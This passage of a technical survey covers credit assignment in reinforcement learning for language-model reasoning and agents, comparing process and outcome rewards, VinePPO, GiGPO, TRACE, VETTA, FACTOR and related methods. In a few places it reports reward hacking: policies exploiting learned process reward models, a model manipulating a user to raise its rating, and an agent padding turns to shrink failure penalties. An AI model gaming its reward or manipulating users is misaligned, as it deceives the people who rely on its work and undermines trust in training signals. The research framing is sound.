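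The outcome-based model trained on its own solutions that ended in the right answer, while the process-based model imitated solutions written by people. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether the final answer will be right. The process reward model (PRM) learned from human annotators, who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels.

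Some models then learned through reinforcement learning to imitate the best of their own attempts. With the ORM, the best attempt was the highest-scoring of 96 complete solutions. With the PRM, the model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
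| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Own solutions with right answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement with the ORM | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement with the PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The first two rows show the best-known result. Both kinds of training produced about the same number of right answers, but the model trained on outcomes made more mistakes in its reasoning. That difference comes from imitating human solutions rather than from rewarding steps. The last two rows compare the two rewards directly and show almost no difference. The ORM model's trace error ranges from 0 to 6.8%, depending on whether one rater or both must object to a step, and the PRM model's range is almost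 the same.

The ORM seems to have done so well because it had learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this result may not carry over to other subjects. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but in other settings a bad step can improve the outcome. For example, manipulating a user may well improve the user's rating.

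Reward models also helped more with choosing solutions than with training. The model trained to imitate human solutions got 41.1% of the problems wrong when it wrote one solution per problem, always taking the most likely next token. Reinforcement learning with the ORM cut this to 31.2%, and with the PRM to 34.4%. Letting either reward model choose among 96 solutions, without reinforcement learning, cut it to below 15%.

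Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI followed in 2023 with a much larger set of human labels, PRM800K, which covers about 800,000 steps. They used MATH, a set of competition problems harder than GSM8K. By using their PRM to choose among finished solutions, they solved 78% of a representative subset. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, write that the PRM clearly beat an ORM on MATH, and suggest that GSM8K had shown no such gap because its solutions need fewer steps.

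This is strong evidence for using step labels to choose among solutions, but a reward model that chooses well can still be a bad training reward. Training changes what the model writes, pushing it towards anything the reward model overrates, while selection only picks from what the model already writes.

### Where step labels come from

Human labels for difficult mathematics are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* replaces the annotators with sampling. It cuts a solution off after a given step and has a second model, the completer, write eight continuations from that point. The soft label for the step is the share of continuations that reach the known answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does. If three of the eight are right, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. *Math-Shepherd* uses a 7-billion-parameter completer to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000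 to MATH problems, and trains its PRM on the hard labels.

Math-Shepherd tested its PRM both as a selector and as a training reward. Choosing among 256 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-67B, the PRM got 47.0% of the MATH subset right, against 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for a majority vote. As a reward for PPO, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy without any selection from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH and from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K. PPO with the ORM's score at the end of the solution reached 31.3% on MATH and 81.8% on GSM8K. When LLaMA2-7B was trained with PPO, the PRM beat the ORM by 0.8 points on MATH and 2.4 on GSM8K.

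These gains are real but small, and the baseline was a learned ORM. A program that compares the final answer with the known one would have been a stronger baseline. The reward for each step was also its score rather than the change in score, and Jia and colleagues showed that rewarding the score itself can change which policy is best.

Labelling every step this way takes a lot of sampling. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a way to reduce it by finding only the first error, which is all that training a PRM requires. A method called OmegaPRM finds this error by binary search. It tests the middle of the solution, moves to the earlier or later half depending on the result, and repeats. For a wrong solution of 16 steps, this takes about four sets of continuations instead of 16.

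A judge model reads the problem and the solution and marks each step as right or wrong, as a human annotator would, without needing continuations. Its labels are only as good as its mathematical ability. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier for ordinary written proofs using labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), another method, PRIME, derives an implicit step reward from outcome labels alone and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's latest attempts.

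### When a correct step gets a low score

The share of successful continuations depends on the completer as well as the step. Suppose a solution correctly reduces a problem to a difficult integral, which the completer can solve one time in ten. The soft label will be about 0.1, even though the step is correct. There is also a 43% chance that all eight continuations fail, in which case the hard label marks the step as incorrect.

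The hard label can just as easily mark a wrong step as correct. If the completer notices and repairs a step's error one time in five, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the eight continuations will succeed and the step will be labeled correct.

Alibaba's Qwen team ran into both problems while building its own PRMs (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*). The team trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from different sources, then tested how well each PRM chose the best of eight solutions and how well it found the first error in solutions from the ProcessBench benchmark. ProcessBench's F1 score is high only if the PRM both locates errors and accepts error-free solutions.

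| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Right answers, best of 8 (%) | Finding errors, average F1 | Finding errors, OlympiadBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 13.7 |
| Continuations, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 19.4 |
| Judge model, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 39.4 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 50.7 |

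Labels from continuations generalized worst, even with more than three times as much data as the human labels. The gap was widest on the hardest problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's continuation labels accepted only 41% of the error-free solutions, while the PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted 97%. We would expect this if the completer often failed after correct steps. On GSM8K, where the completer seldom fails, the continuation labels gave the best F1, 74.0 against 68.2 for the human labels and 60.9 for the judge's. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data erred in the other direction, accepting 94% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions but locating only 7% of the errors.

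The judge's labels and the continuation-based labels cover the same solutions, so they can be compared directly. The human labels cover different solutions, so some of their advantage may come from the data rather than the annotators.

In the best-of-8 column the order is nearly reversed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through bad steps. Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, so a PRM isn't penalized for scoring bad steps highly, and one that gives them low scores may reject a solution with the right answer. The differences are also small, and a majority vote over the same eight solutions scored 66.2%, higher than any of the PRMs. To address the problem, the team kept only the solutions for which the judge and the continuations agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as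 one trained on all of the judge's labels.

Whether a low score for a correct step is a mistake depends on the score's purpose. A developer who wants sound reasoning needs a score that reflects whether the step itself is correct. But the advantage in policy gradient training measures how the step changes the model's expected reward. If the model nearly always fails after setting up an integral, then setting one up is a poor choice for that model at that point in training, and a different method might work better. This estimate has to be for the model being trained, and a process reward model (PRM) built from the continuations of another model, or of an earlier version of the same model, doesn't provide that.

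### Step credit without a reward model

VinePPO, a variant of PPO, replaces the critic with up-to-date forecasts sampled from the current policy. The policy generates several continuations from an intermediate point in a solution, and the share that reach the right answer becomes that point's value. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and six of nine after it, the step's advantage is +0.33. Zhang's survey lists VinePPO among the token-level methods, but VinePPO computes these values at the boundaries between reasoning steps.

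In measurements on MATH problems, only a few reasoning steps greatly change the chance of success, so crediting steps individually might help. The critic in ordinary PPO often fails to distinguish promising steps from useless ones, which may be why GRPO does about as well without a critic.

Estimating the value of each step from sampled continuations requires generating extra text. A continuation is on average about half as long as a complete solution, so sampling eight from each of the nine inner boundaries of a ten-step solution produces as much text as 36 complete solutions. For a 30,000-token reasoning trace divided into 300 steps, it produces as much as almost 1,200 complete traces. Later methods therefore try to estimate values at fewer points or to use each continuation more than once.

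*Segment Policy Optimization* (2025), or SPO, estimates values only at the ends of longer segments. Giving each segment its own credit worked better than using one advantage for the whole response, and going down to single tokens added little. For long reasoning, SPO arranges the samples in a tree, and this version beat GRPO by 7 to 11 percentage points on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Those tests limited context to 2,000 or 4,000 tokens, far less than current reasoning models use, so some of the gain may come from answers fitting within the limit more often.

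In a tree, several attempts share an opening and then branch. Training can use each branch as a complete attempt, and the average result of the branches below a point estimates that point's value. Four attempts that share their first half require generating only as much text as two and a half separate ones. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this to get more attempts from a fixed budget. The equivalence that Sullivan and Koller proved for GRPO also applies here, except that tree search creates the shared openings deliberately.

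*TreeRL* (2025) calculates a reward for each step from such a tree. A step near the root belongs to many attempts, so it would enter the update many times. TreeRL divides the step's reward by the square root of the number of attempts that pass through it, which improved results. This is a compromise between GRPO, which doesn't correct for the repetition, and Sullivan and Koller's variant, which divides by the full number.

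*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* keeps a learned value function but makes prediction easier by giving the value model other attempts at the same problem, along with their rewards, before it predicts the result of the current one. These attempts show what the grader accepts and how the current policy tends to reason. Methods like GRPO already sample several attempts per problem, so the examples need no extra sampling.

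### Shapley values for reasoning steps

All of these methods credit a step with the change it made when it appeared, which can be unfair when steps overlap. For example, if two steps in a solution supply the same key fact, the model might succeed 20% of the time without either and 80% of the time with one or both. The first step would then get +0.6 and the second would get nothing. Shapley values, which SCAR applied to preference scores, average a step's contribution over different orders and would give each step +0.3.

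*SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning for reasoning. The method rearranges the steps of a solution into alternative chains, measures what each step adds in each chain, and uses the averages as a baseline for the advantage. It can then drop steps with zero credit, which shortens the reasoning. On seven benchmarks, SSVPO beat GRPO and DAPO, which use only outcomes, as well as VinePPO and SPO. The largest gain in accuracy was 11.6%, and the largest reduction in tokens was 18.1%.

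SSVPO depends on whether reasoning steps can be reordered. *SPRM* (2026) proves that if the written order is the only admissible one, a step's Shapley credit is the change in value from before the step to after it, which is the quantity VinePPO estimates. SSVPO can therefore differ from VinePPO only through the reordered chains, but many steps make no sense before the ones they build on. Ten steps also have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so SSVPO can't try them all.

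Fair credit is also not always useful. In the example, the second step repeats something already in the solution. Crediting steps in the order they were written gives the repetition nothing, which a developer who wants shorter answers would prefer. The ordinary Shapley value gives it some credit and so reinforces it.

### Why DeepSeek trained R1 on outcomes

While others were refining step rewards, the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved large gains without them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO directly from a base model, without any human-written examples of reasoning. Its reward gave equal weight to the final answer and the format. Answers to mathematics problems were compared with known answers, and programs were run on test cases. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to check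 its own work and try alternative approaches, although the reward did not score those steps.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models (PRMs) early in the project and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to judge whether a given step is correct, since labels from models may be poor and labels from people don't scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek found PRMs good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged their benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra compute. It gives no figures for that judgement, and adds that its failure does not show that the approach cannot work.

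The objection about hacking has some support. *Stop Summation* (2025) and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) both report policies that learned to exploit a PRM during training. But this happens because the reward model is learned, rather than because it scores steps. DeepSeek avoided learned outcome models for reasoning tasks for the same reason. VinePPO and the tree methods avoid this problem because they compute all their values from checked final answers, though they still have to choose where to divide the text and spend compute on sampling.

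DeepSeek's results with small models are a further reason for caution. Its first attempts at reinforcement learning, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, did not meaningfully improve performance on AIME, though larger models did improve. Math-Shepherd's training gains came from 7-billion-parameter models on much easier problems, so they may be weak evidence about training at DeepSeek's scale.

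Outcome rewards have remained in use since, and Xiaomi's 2026 agent training supplements them with automatic rules instead of a learned PRM. Some researchers are moving to coarser units of credit. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues argue that PPO's token-level credit is unstable over long reasoning and propose a version that assigns credit to the whole response.

Rewarding only the final answer can damage reasoning even when the answer is easy to check. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) tested this on logic problems by varying the share of the reward that depended on the reasoning trace rather than the final answer. When only the final answer counted, the model became worse than it had been before reinforcement learning at abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some observations. Basing 20% of the reward on the trace undid the damage. These problems are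 a favourable setting for step rewards, because the trace can be scored without a fallible process reward model.

### Comparisons at equal compute

Many of the results above compare methods at an equal number of training steps or problems, which favors methods that sample more per problem. Math-Shepherd's PRM, for example, needed eight continuations to label each step, while the ORM needed only a check of each solution's final answer. A GRPO developer with enough compute for 36 extra solutions could instead use it for a larger group or more problems.

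The experiment by Uesato and colleagues came close to a fair test, perhaps by accident, because both methods generated about the same amount of text. Reinforcement with the ORM sampled 96 complete solutions per problem, while reinforcement with the PRM sampled 96 candidates for each step in turn. The final-answer error was 12.7% with the ORM and 12.9% with the PRM, which also needed human step labels.

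Whether a PRM beats a majority vote at choosing among finished solutions depends on the models and the number of samples. With 256 solutions per problem, Math-Shepherd's PRM beat the vote for all three models tested, by 1.6 to 8.3 points. With eight solutions from a stronger 2024 model, the vote beat every PRM in the Qwen comparison, and it needs no second model to score the solutions.

Tree-based methods have the strongest case for an advantage at equal compute, because they get step credit from text that training already uses. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 olympiad-level problems, TreeRL's search did better than independent sampling at every inference budget tested. This result measures how well the search finds answers and is only indirect evidence of how much the model learns from them. In SPO's comparison of ways to divide a response, the best one also used the smallest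 sampling budget, so a few well-placed value estimates can work better than many evenly spaced ones.

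## How is credit divided across an agent's turns?

Methods for reasoning steps can sample continuations freely because a model can resume a written solution from any line. This is harder with an agent because the environment also shapes the episode. The same command may time out on one attempt and succeed on the next, so a good action can have a bad result. The agent sees only part of the environment, and may not know what is in a file it hasn't opened. Websites and databases change, so researchers often can't restore a turn exactly to test what an action caused. Much of the text in an episode is also tool output, which is excluded from the loss.

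Research has moved towards these problems. Zhang's survey covers January 2024 to July 2026 and includes 69 papers, selected from 92 candidates. Fifty-six of the selected papers introduce a method for assigning credit, and the other 13 contribute something related, such as infrastructure. Of the 56 methods, 31 are for agents or for both agents and reasoning, 21 are for reasoning alone and 4 are for groups of agents. These totals cover the whole period, so they don't show when the work shifted towards agents, but Zhang dates the rapid growth of agent training to 2025. Zhang also cautions that the survey is not a systematic review.

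The simplest approach treats every turn as a separate training example and gives each one the advantage of the whole episode. *TAPO* (2026) describes this as the usual practice in recent work. Zhang links it to the "echo trap", in which agents settle into repeating themselves because the signal is too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

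GRPO already gives finer credit where several attempts share the same text, but agents' histories soon diverge. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, recover some of this credit by matching the state of the environment instead of the text. If two attempts reach the same shop page, even by different routes, their method, GiGPO, can compare them there.

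GiGPO samples a group of episodes from the same starting state and gives each episode an advantage $A^E$, as GRPO does. It then goes back through the episodes and collects all the actions that agents took from an identical state. For each action it computes the discounted reward that followed, and subtracts the average for that state to get a second advantage, $A^S$. The action's final advantage is

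$$A=A^E+\omega A^S$$

with $\omega=1$ in the experiments. Both parts can also divide by a standard deviation.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with two shopping episodes. In the first, the agent opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In the second, it moves to the next page of results and never finds the item. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, a reward of 1 for success and no division by the standard deviation, a simplified version works out as follows:

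| Episode, turn | Page | Action | Discounted reward | $A^E$ | $A^S$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, turn 1 | Search results | Opens the wrong item | 0.73 | +0.5 | +0.19 | +0.69 |
| 1, turn 2 | Wrong item | Goes back | 0.81 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.50 |
| 1, turn 3 | Search results | Opens the right item | 0.90 | +0.5 | +0.36 | +0.86 |
| 1, turn 4 | Right item | Buys it | 1.00 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.50 |
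| 2, turn 1 | Search results | Goes to the next page | 0 | −0.5 | −0.54 | −1.04 |

GiGPO ranks the three actions on the results page in a sensible order. But only the discount gives the right click more credit than the wrong one, since both came before the same success. The wrong click also gets more credit than the purchase, because GiGPO compares it with an action that led to failure and has no other action to compare with the purchase. The comparison also ignores what the agent knew on its second visit to the results page, when it had already ruled out one item.

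Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.1 million products. They sampled eight episodes per task and averaged over three seeds. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the version without standard deviations raised the success rate from GRPO's 72.8% to 86.1% on ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 67.4% on WebShop. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 77.6% to 90.2% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 75.2% on WebShop. The matching adds about half a second to a six-minute training iteration.

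These environments suit GiGPO because their states often recur. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the distinct states in a group appeared more than once. At first, this was partly because untrained agents repeated invalid actions or moved in loops. Later, most states appeared six to eight times as the eight attempts converged on a similar route. When no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Small differences between equivalent states can also prevent them from being matched.

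### Turn credit from a known answer

A search agent may rarely return to the same state, because each new query brings up different results. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the correct answer, which the developer knows during training. If the agent has found useful evidence, a language model given the episode so far should assign the correct answer a higher probability. TRACE measures this probability with a frozen copy of the starting model, so it needs neither a critic nor extra continuations.

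The method cuts the episode after each tool result. Let $S_k$ be the text after $k$ tool calls and $y^*$ the correct answer, with $|y^*|$ tokens. The remaining gap and the credit for the next tool call are

$$d_k=-\frac{1}{|y^*|}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid S_k)+\epsilon,\qquad \delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A tool call that halves the gap earns $\log 2\approx0.69$, whether the gap falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.4 to 0.2. A search may return only links, with the evidence appearing when the agent opens one, so each turn receives a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two turns. TRACE multiplies this by 0.2 and adds it to the usual outcome advantage. The last few turns also get an extra share of the outcome.

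In one successful episode, the agent had to name the manager of a suicide-prevention programme on the railways. Its four tool calls received credits of +1.63, −1.03, −1.04 and +6.05, and the last call opened the page with the name. In a failed episode, the agent had to count how many of three women had a certain surname. The frozen model already assigned a high probability to the correct answer, 2, when the agent searched an incomplete page for "Bush" and found no match. That search received −4.05, and the agent then answered 0. Outcome rewards alone would have penalized all seven tool calls in that episode equally, including the useful ones. Credits this large would be hard to reach with the $\epsilon$ of 0.1 used in training, so these examples probably use a smaller value.

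Before averaging, the credits telescope, so an agent gains nothing by repeating a search. But TRACE does not subtract the final value at the end of the episode, as potential-based shaping requires. An agent that gathers good evidence therefore keeps the credit for it even if the episode fails. Tao and colleagues want this because it rewards progress when the agent cannot yet finish a task. However, it also means the turn credit could change which policy is best.

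Two Qwen3 models were trained on synthetic questions that require evidence from several documents. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark with a fixed collection of documents.

| Training | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 36.4 |
| GSPO | 29.7 | 39.7 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 33.0 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 42.6 |

Outcome rewards alone account for about four fifths of the improvement over the untrained models. TRACE also beat GRPO on three benchmarks that use the open web. Over all four benchmarks, TRACE averaged 34.0% and GRPO 29.5% with the smaller model, and 38.1% and 32.5% with the larger one. GiGPO did worse than GRPO with both models. The two methods would have made the same updates if no states had recurred, so either the few matches between states were misleading or the difference is noise. The scores have no error bars,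 and Tao and colleagues describe their ablations as single training runs.

The length of the averaging window also matters. The best setting reached 35.6% with the smaller model, while the longest window scored 28.9%, below plain GRPO. Episodes were short by the standards of coding agents, averaging 4.5 tool calls in one set of 830 evaluation attempts, against a limit of 60. TRACE also depends on a short, known answer. A program can be repaired correctly in many ways, so the probability of one patch may be a poor measure of progress.

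### Critics that forecast once per turn

A critic can learn to forecast the reward without an answer key. ArCHer, from early 2024, learns a value for each complete message and uses it to guide training on the tokens. Turn-PPO, from 2025, applies PPO to whole turns, treating each response as a single action with one advantage and one importance ratio. Its critic forecasts the reward once per turn, before the model starts to write.

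Treating a whole turn as one action, instead of each token, leaves fewer steps between an action and its later effects. With λ at 0.95 per token, a change in the forecast hardly affects the credit of an action a hundred tokens earlier. With λ at 0.95 per turn, a change in the forecast adds 60% of its size to the credit of an action ten turns earlier, even if thousands of tokens lie in between.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, compared Turn-PPO with other methods on Sokoban and ScienceWorld. In Sokoban, the agent, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with vision, looks at a picture of a board and pushes a box onto a target. In ScienceWorld, the agent is Qwen2.5-7B, and it carries out experiments in a text simulation. Sparse rewards are given only for success, while dense rewards also include a penalty for each step and a bonus when the box reaches the target. The table gives success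 rates in percent.

| Method | Source of credit | Sokoban, sparse | Sokoban, dense | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Whole episode | 28.7 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| GiGPO | Episode and repeated states | 63.8 | 47.7 | 40.2 |
| PPO | Critic for each token | 35.4 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| Turn-PPO | Critic for each turn | 78.1 | 78.7 | 50.7 |
| VETTA | Critic for both | 84.9 | 80.7 | 52.2 |

Replacing the token-level critic with a turn-level one more than doubled the success rate on Sokoban and added 10 points on ScienceWorld, but the token-level critic did slightly better on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

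The comparison with GRPO and GiGPO is not entirely even. All methods trained on 128 episodes per update, but for GRPO and GiGPO these were eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, while for the methods with critics they were one attempt at each of 128 tasks. Some of the critics' advantage may come from the greater variety of tasks.

Critics can also use less compute than they have so far. VETTA's critic keeps only the first two of the 28 layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On ALFWorld, this cut the critic's time per training step from 152 seconds to 20, and the success rate was higher than with all 28 layers.

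### From a turn's credit to its tokens

The optimizer applies each turn's credit to that turn's tokens, and turn length can distort the result. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a six-token action with a credit of 0.6 and a three-token action with a credit of 1.0. If the loss averages over all tokens together, the first action has a total weight of 3.6 and the second has 3.0, so the less useful action has more influence.

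FACTOR sets the credit for each action before considering its tokens. It restores the environment at two points in an episode, samples four short continuations from each and trains a small value network on the results. An action's credit is its immediate reward plus the change in estimated value. FACTOR sets the value at the start to the episode's baseline and the value at the end to zero. As with RUDDER, the credits therefore add up to the original total credit, even if poor estimates assign some of it to the wrong action.

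FACTOR then divides each action's credit with the help of hindsight. A frozen copy of the current model reads the environment's reply and scores the tokens of the action again. For instance, if the reply shows that a drawer is empty, the word "drawer" may look less likely in hindsight, and it will take more of the blame if the action had negative credit. With $\Delta_j$ for the change in the log-probability of token $j$, $A$ for the action's credit and $L$ for its number of tokens, the token's weight is

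$$\omega_j=(1-\eta)+\eta L\,\operatorname{softmax}_j\big(\operatorname{sign}(A)\,\Delta_j\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets how far the weights depart from 1. FACTOR also limits $\Delta_j$ to between −3 and 3. Suppose an action has three tokens, a credit of +0.6 and changes of 1, 0 and 0. With $\eta=0.7$, the weights are 1.51, 0.75 and 0.75, and the tokens receive +0.91, +0.45 and +0.45. The average is still 0.6, and no token can receive credit of the opposite sign. Finally, the loss averages over the tokens of each action first and then over actions, so length no longer matters. All of this applies only to the words of the action itself. The reasoning before it keeps the advantage of the whole episode.

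Ma and colleagues compared FACTOR with SERL, an earlier method that also reweights tokens in hindsight but starts from a single advantage for the whole episode. With Qwen2.5-7B, FACTOR scored 2.2 points higher than SERL on ALFWorld, 2.4 on WebShop and 4.2 on ScienceWorld, and it scored higher with all three seeds on each benchmark. With Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.8 to 2.9 points higher. Most of the gain came from the credit for actions, since removing it lowered scores by 1.9 to 3.5 points. Removing the division of credit among tokens lowered scores by 1.6 points on WebShop and 2.1 on ScienceWorld, and made almost no difference on ALFWorld.

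The continuations make FACTOR use 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL and 1.25 times as much running time. With extra steps to match the computing time, SERL was still 1.6 points behind on ALFWorld and 1.8 on WebShop. That comparison does not equalize the number of interactions, which matters more for a slow website than for a text game. FACTOR also needs an environment that it can restore.

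VETTA gets credit for turns and tokens from the same critic, which has one output for each. Simply adding the two advantages would count the general quality of a turn twice, so VETTA first subtracts the average token advantage within the turn:

$$A_{k,j}=A_k^{\text{turn}}+\alpha\left(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}}-\overline{A_k^{\text{tok}}}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the turn, $j$ is the token and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The average credit over a turn's tokens is always $A_k^{\text{turn}}$. Unlike FACTOR, VETTA applies the correction to the reasoning as well, and a token's credit can have the opposite sign to its turn's.

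In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to look at a book under a desk lamp. It walks to the desk, picks up the book and switches on the lamp, and these turns have advantages of 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875. In the last turn, a correction of +0.421 raises the advantage of the word "desklamp" from 1.875 to 2.296. In the turn before, a correction of −0.695 lowers the advantage of the word "from" to 1.653.

It is tempting to read these numbers as what each word contributed. But VETTA sets both γ and λ to 1 for tokens, so a token's advantage is the reward still to come minus the critic's forecast just before that token. The reward is the same for every token in the turn, so subtracting the average removes it, leaving

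$$A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}}-\overline{A_k^{\text{tok}}}=\overline{V_k}-V_{k,j}$$

where $V_{k,j}$ is the forecast before token $j$ and $\overline{V_k}$ is its average over the turn. "Desklamp" gets extra credit because the forecast was 0.421 below average when the model wrote it. Writing the word did not raise the forecast, since the next word, "1", has a correction of +0.441. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the correction does not show what would happen if the model had chosen a different token.

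The correction still seems to help. In single runs on WebShop with Qwen2.5-1.5B, VETTA solved 72.8% of tasks. Adding the token advantages without subtracting the average gave 55.0%. Training the critic and policy with turn credit alone gave 68.0%, so the token correction added about 5 points. The benefit also depends heavily on $\alpha$. On WebShop, the average success rate was 73.8% with $\alpha=3$ but 59.7% with $\alpha=1$, which is below GiGPO's 67.4%. On ALFWorld, $\alpha=1$ did better, with 91.9% compared to 79.8% for $\alpha=3$. The main results use the better value for each benchmark.

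With the 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA reached 95.5% on ALFWorld, against 94.3% for Turn-PPO and 90.2% for GiGPO. On WebShop it reached 76.0%, against 75.2% for GiGPO. Chen and colleagues copied the GRPO and GiGPO scores from Feng and colleagues, who averaged over several seeds. The spread for VETTA comes from sampling answers three times from one trained model, so it does not measure how much results would vary between training runs. VETTA's scores are not comparable with FACTOR's because the two were tested on different tasks. Chen and colleagues used 140 ALFWorld tasks from the "seen" set and 500 from WebShop, while Ma and colleagues used 134 from the "unseen" set and 1,000 from WebShop.

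### Reasoning tokens and action tokens

An agent usually reasons before it acts, and the action may be only a few words. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that actions made up 2.6 to 15.3% of tokens in four environments, with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. When every token is weighted equally, most of the update therefore comes from reasoning tokens, although only the action affects the environment.

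To find out where the useful signal lies, they measured a frozen model's uncertainty at each token using energy, defined as $-\log\sum_v e^{f_v}$, where $f_v$ is the model's raw score for each possible next token $v$. For every Sokoban task, they compared the average energy with how much the reward varied between attempts. The correlation was 0.54 for action tokens and close to zero for reasoning tokens. This is suggestive, but it comes from one environment and one model. It also does not show that the reasoning was unimportant, since reasoning may well determine the action that follows. Energy is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty, because adding a constant to all the raw scores changes the energy but not the probabilities.

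Their method, ActFocus, leaves the advantages unchanged and adjusts each token's weight in the loss. Reasoning tokens get a weight between 0 and 1, and action tokens get a weight of at least 1 that rises with their energy. If 4% of tokens are action tokens, giving reasoning tokens a weight of 0.1 raises the action tokens' share of the total weight from 4% to at least 29%. The table compares success rates at the end of PPO training with equal weights and with ActFocus.

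| Task | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 3B: 26.2%, then 37.5% | 0.5B: 12.5%, then 34.0% |
| FrozenLake, navigation on slippery ice | 3B: 16.6%, then 27.0% | 0.5B: 5.1%, then 15.6% |
| Sudoku, 4×4 | 1.5B: 81.2%, then 95.7% | 0.5B: 16.2%, then 81.4% |
| WebShop, correct purchase | 3B: 22.7%, then 36.7% | 1.5B: 9.8%, then 26.6% |

The average gain was 17 points with PPO and 34.6 with GRPO. The gain was larger with GRPO partly because GRPO with equal weights was unstable, often reaching a good policy and then losing it before the end of training.

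Reasoning tokens still need some credit. On WebShop, training eventually collapsed when their weight was zero. The best weight was 0.3 on WebShop and 0.1 on Sokoban. He and colleagues suggest that a shopping agent has to keep improving how it words searches and compares products, while the Sokoban model could already reason well enough for its task.

### When one episode becomes many training samples

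Long episodes often don't fit into a model's context, so developers shorten the history as the agent works. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that operates a desktop computer from screenshots. Its context at each turn contains at most three recent screenshots, the last few exchanges and a brief list of its earlier actions. A single continuous transcript can't reproduce these changing contexts, so each turn becomes its own training sample.

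If every sample carries the full advantage of its episode, an episode with more turns gets more weight. For example, with one sample per turn, a success in 10 turns with an advantage of +0.5 contributes +5 in total, while a failure in 40 turns with an advantage of −0.5 contributes −20. Cutting an episode into smaller pieces would also increase its weight, even if the agent's actions were the same.

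Kang and colleagues divide the advantage by the number of turns, $T$:

$$A_t=\frac{r-\bar r}{T}$$

where $r$ is the episode's reward and $\bar r$ is the average for the group. Each turn of the success now gets +0.05 and each turn of the failure gets −0.0125, so the totals are +0.5 and −0.5. The loss also averages over the tokens within each turn, so a long message counts no more than a short one.

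This removes the effect of how a developer splits an episode, but it reproduces the length bias of response averaging, with turns in place of tokens, so an agent can reduce the penalty for failing by taking more turns to fail. A developer who splits episodes arbitrarily could instead count the tokens or turns of the original episode, so that the splits have no effect.

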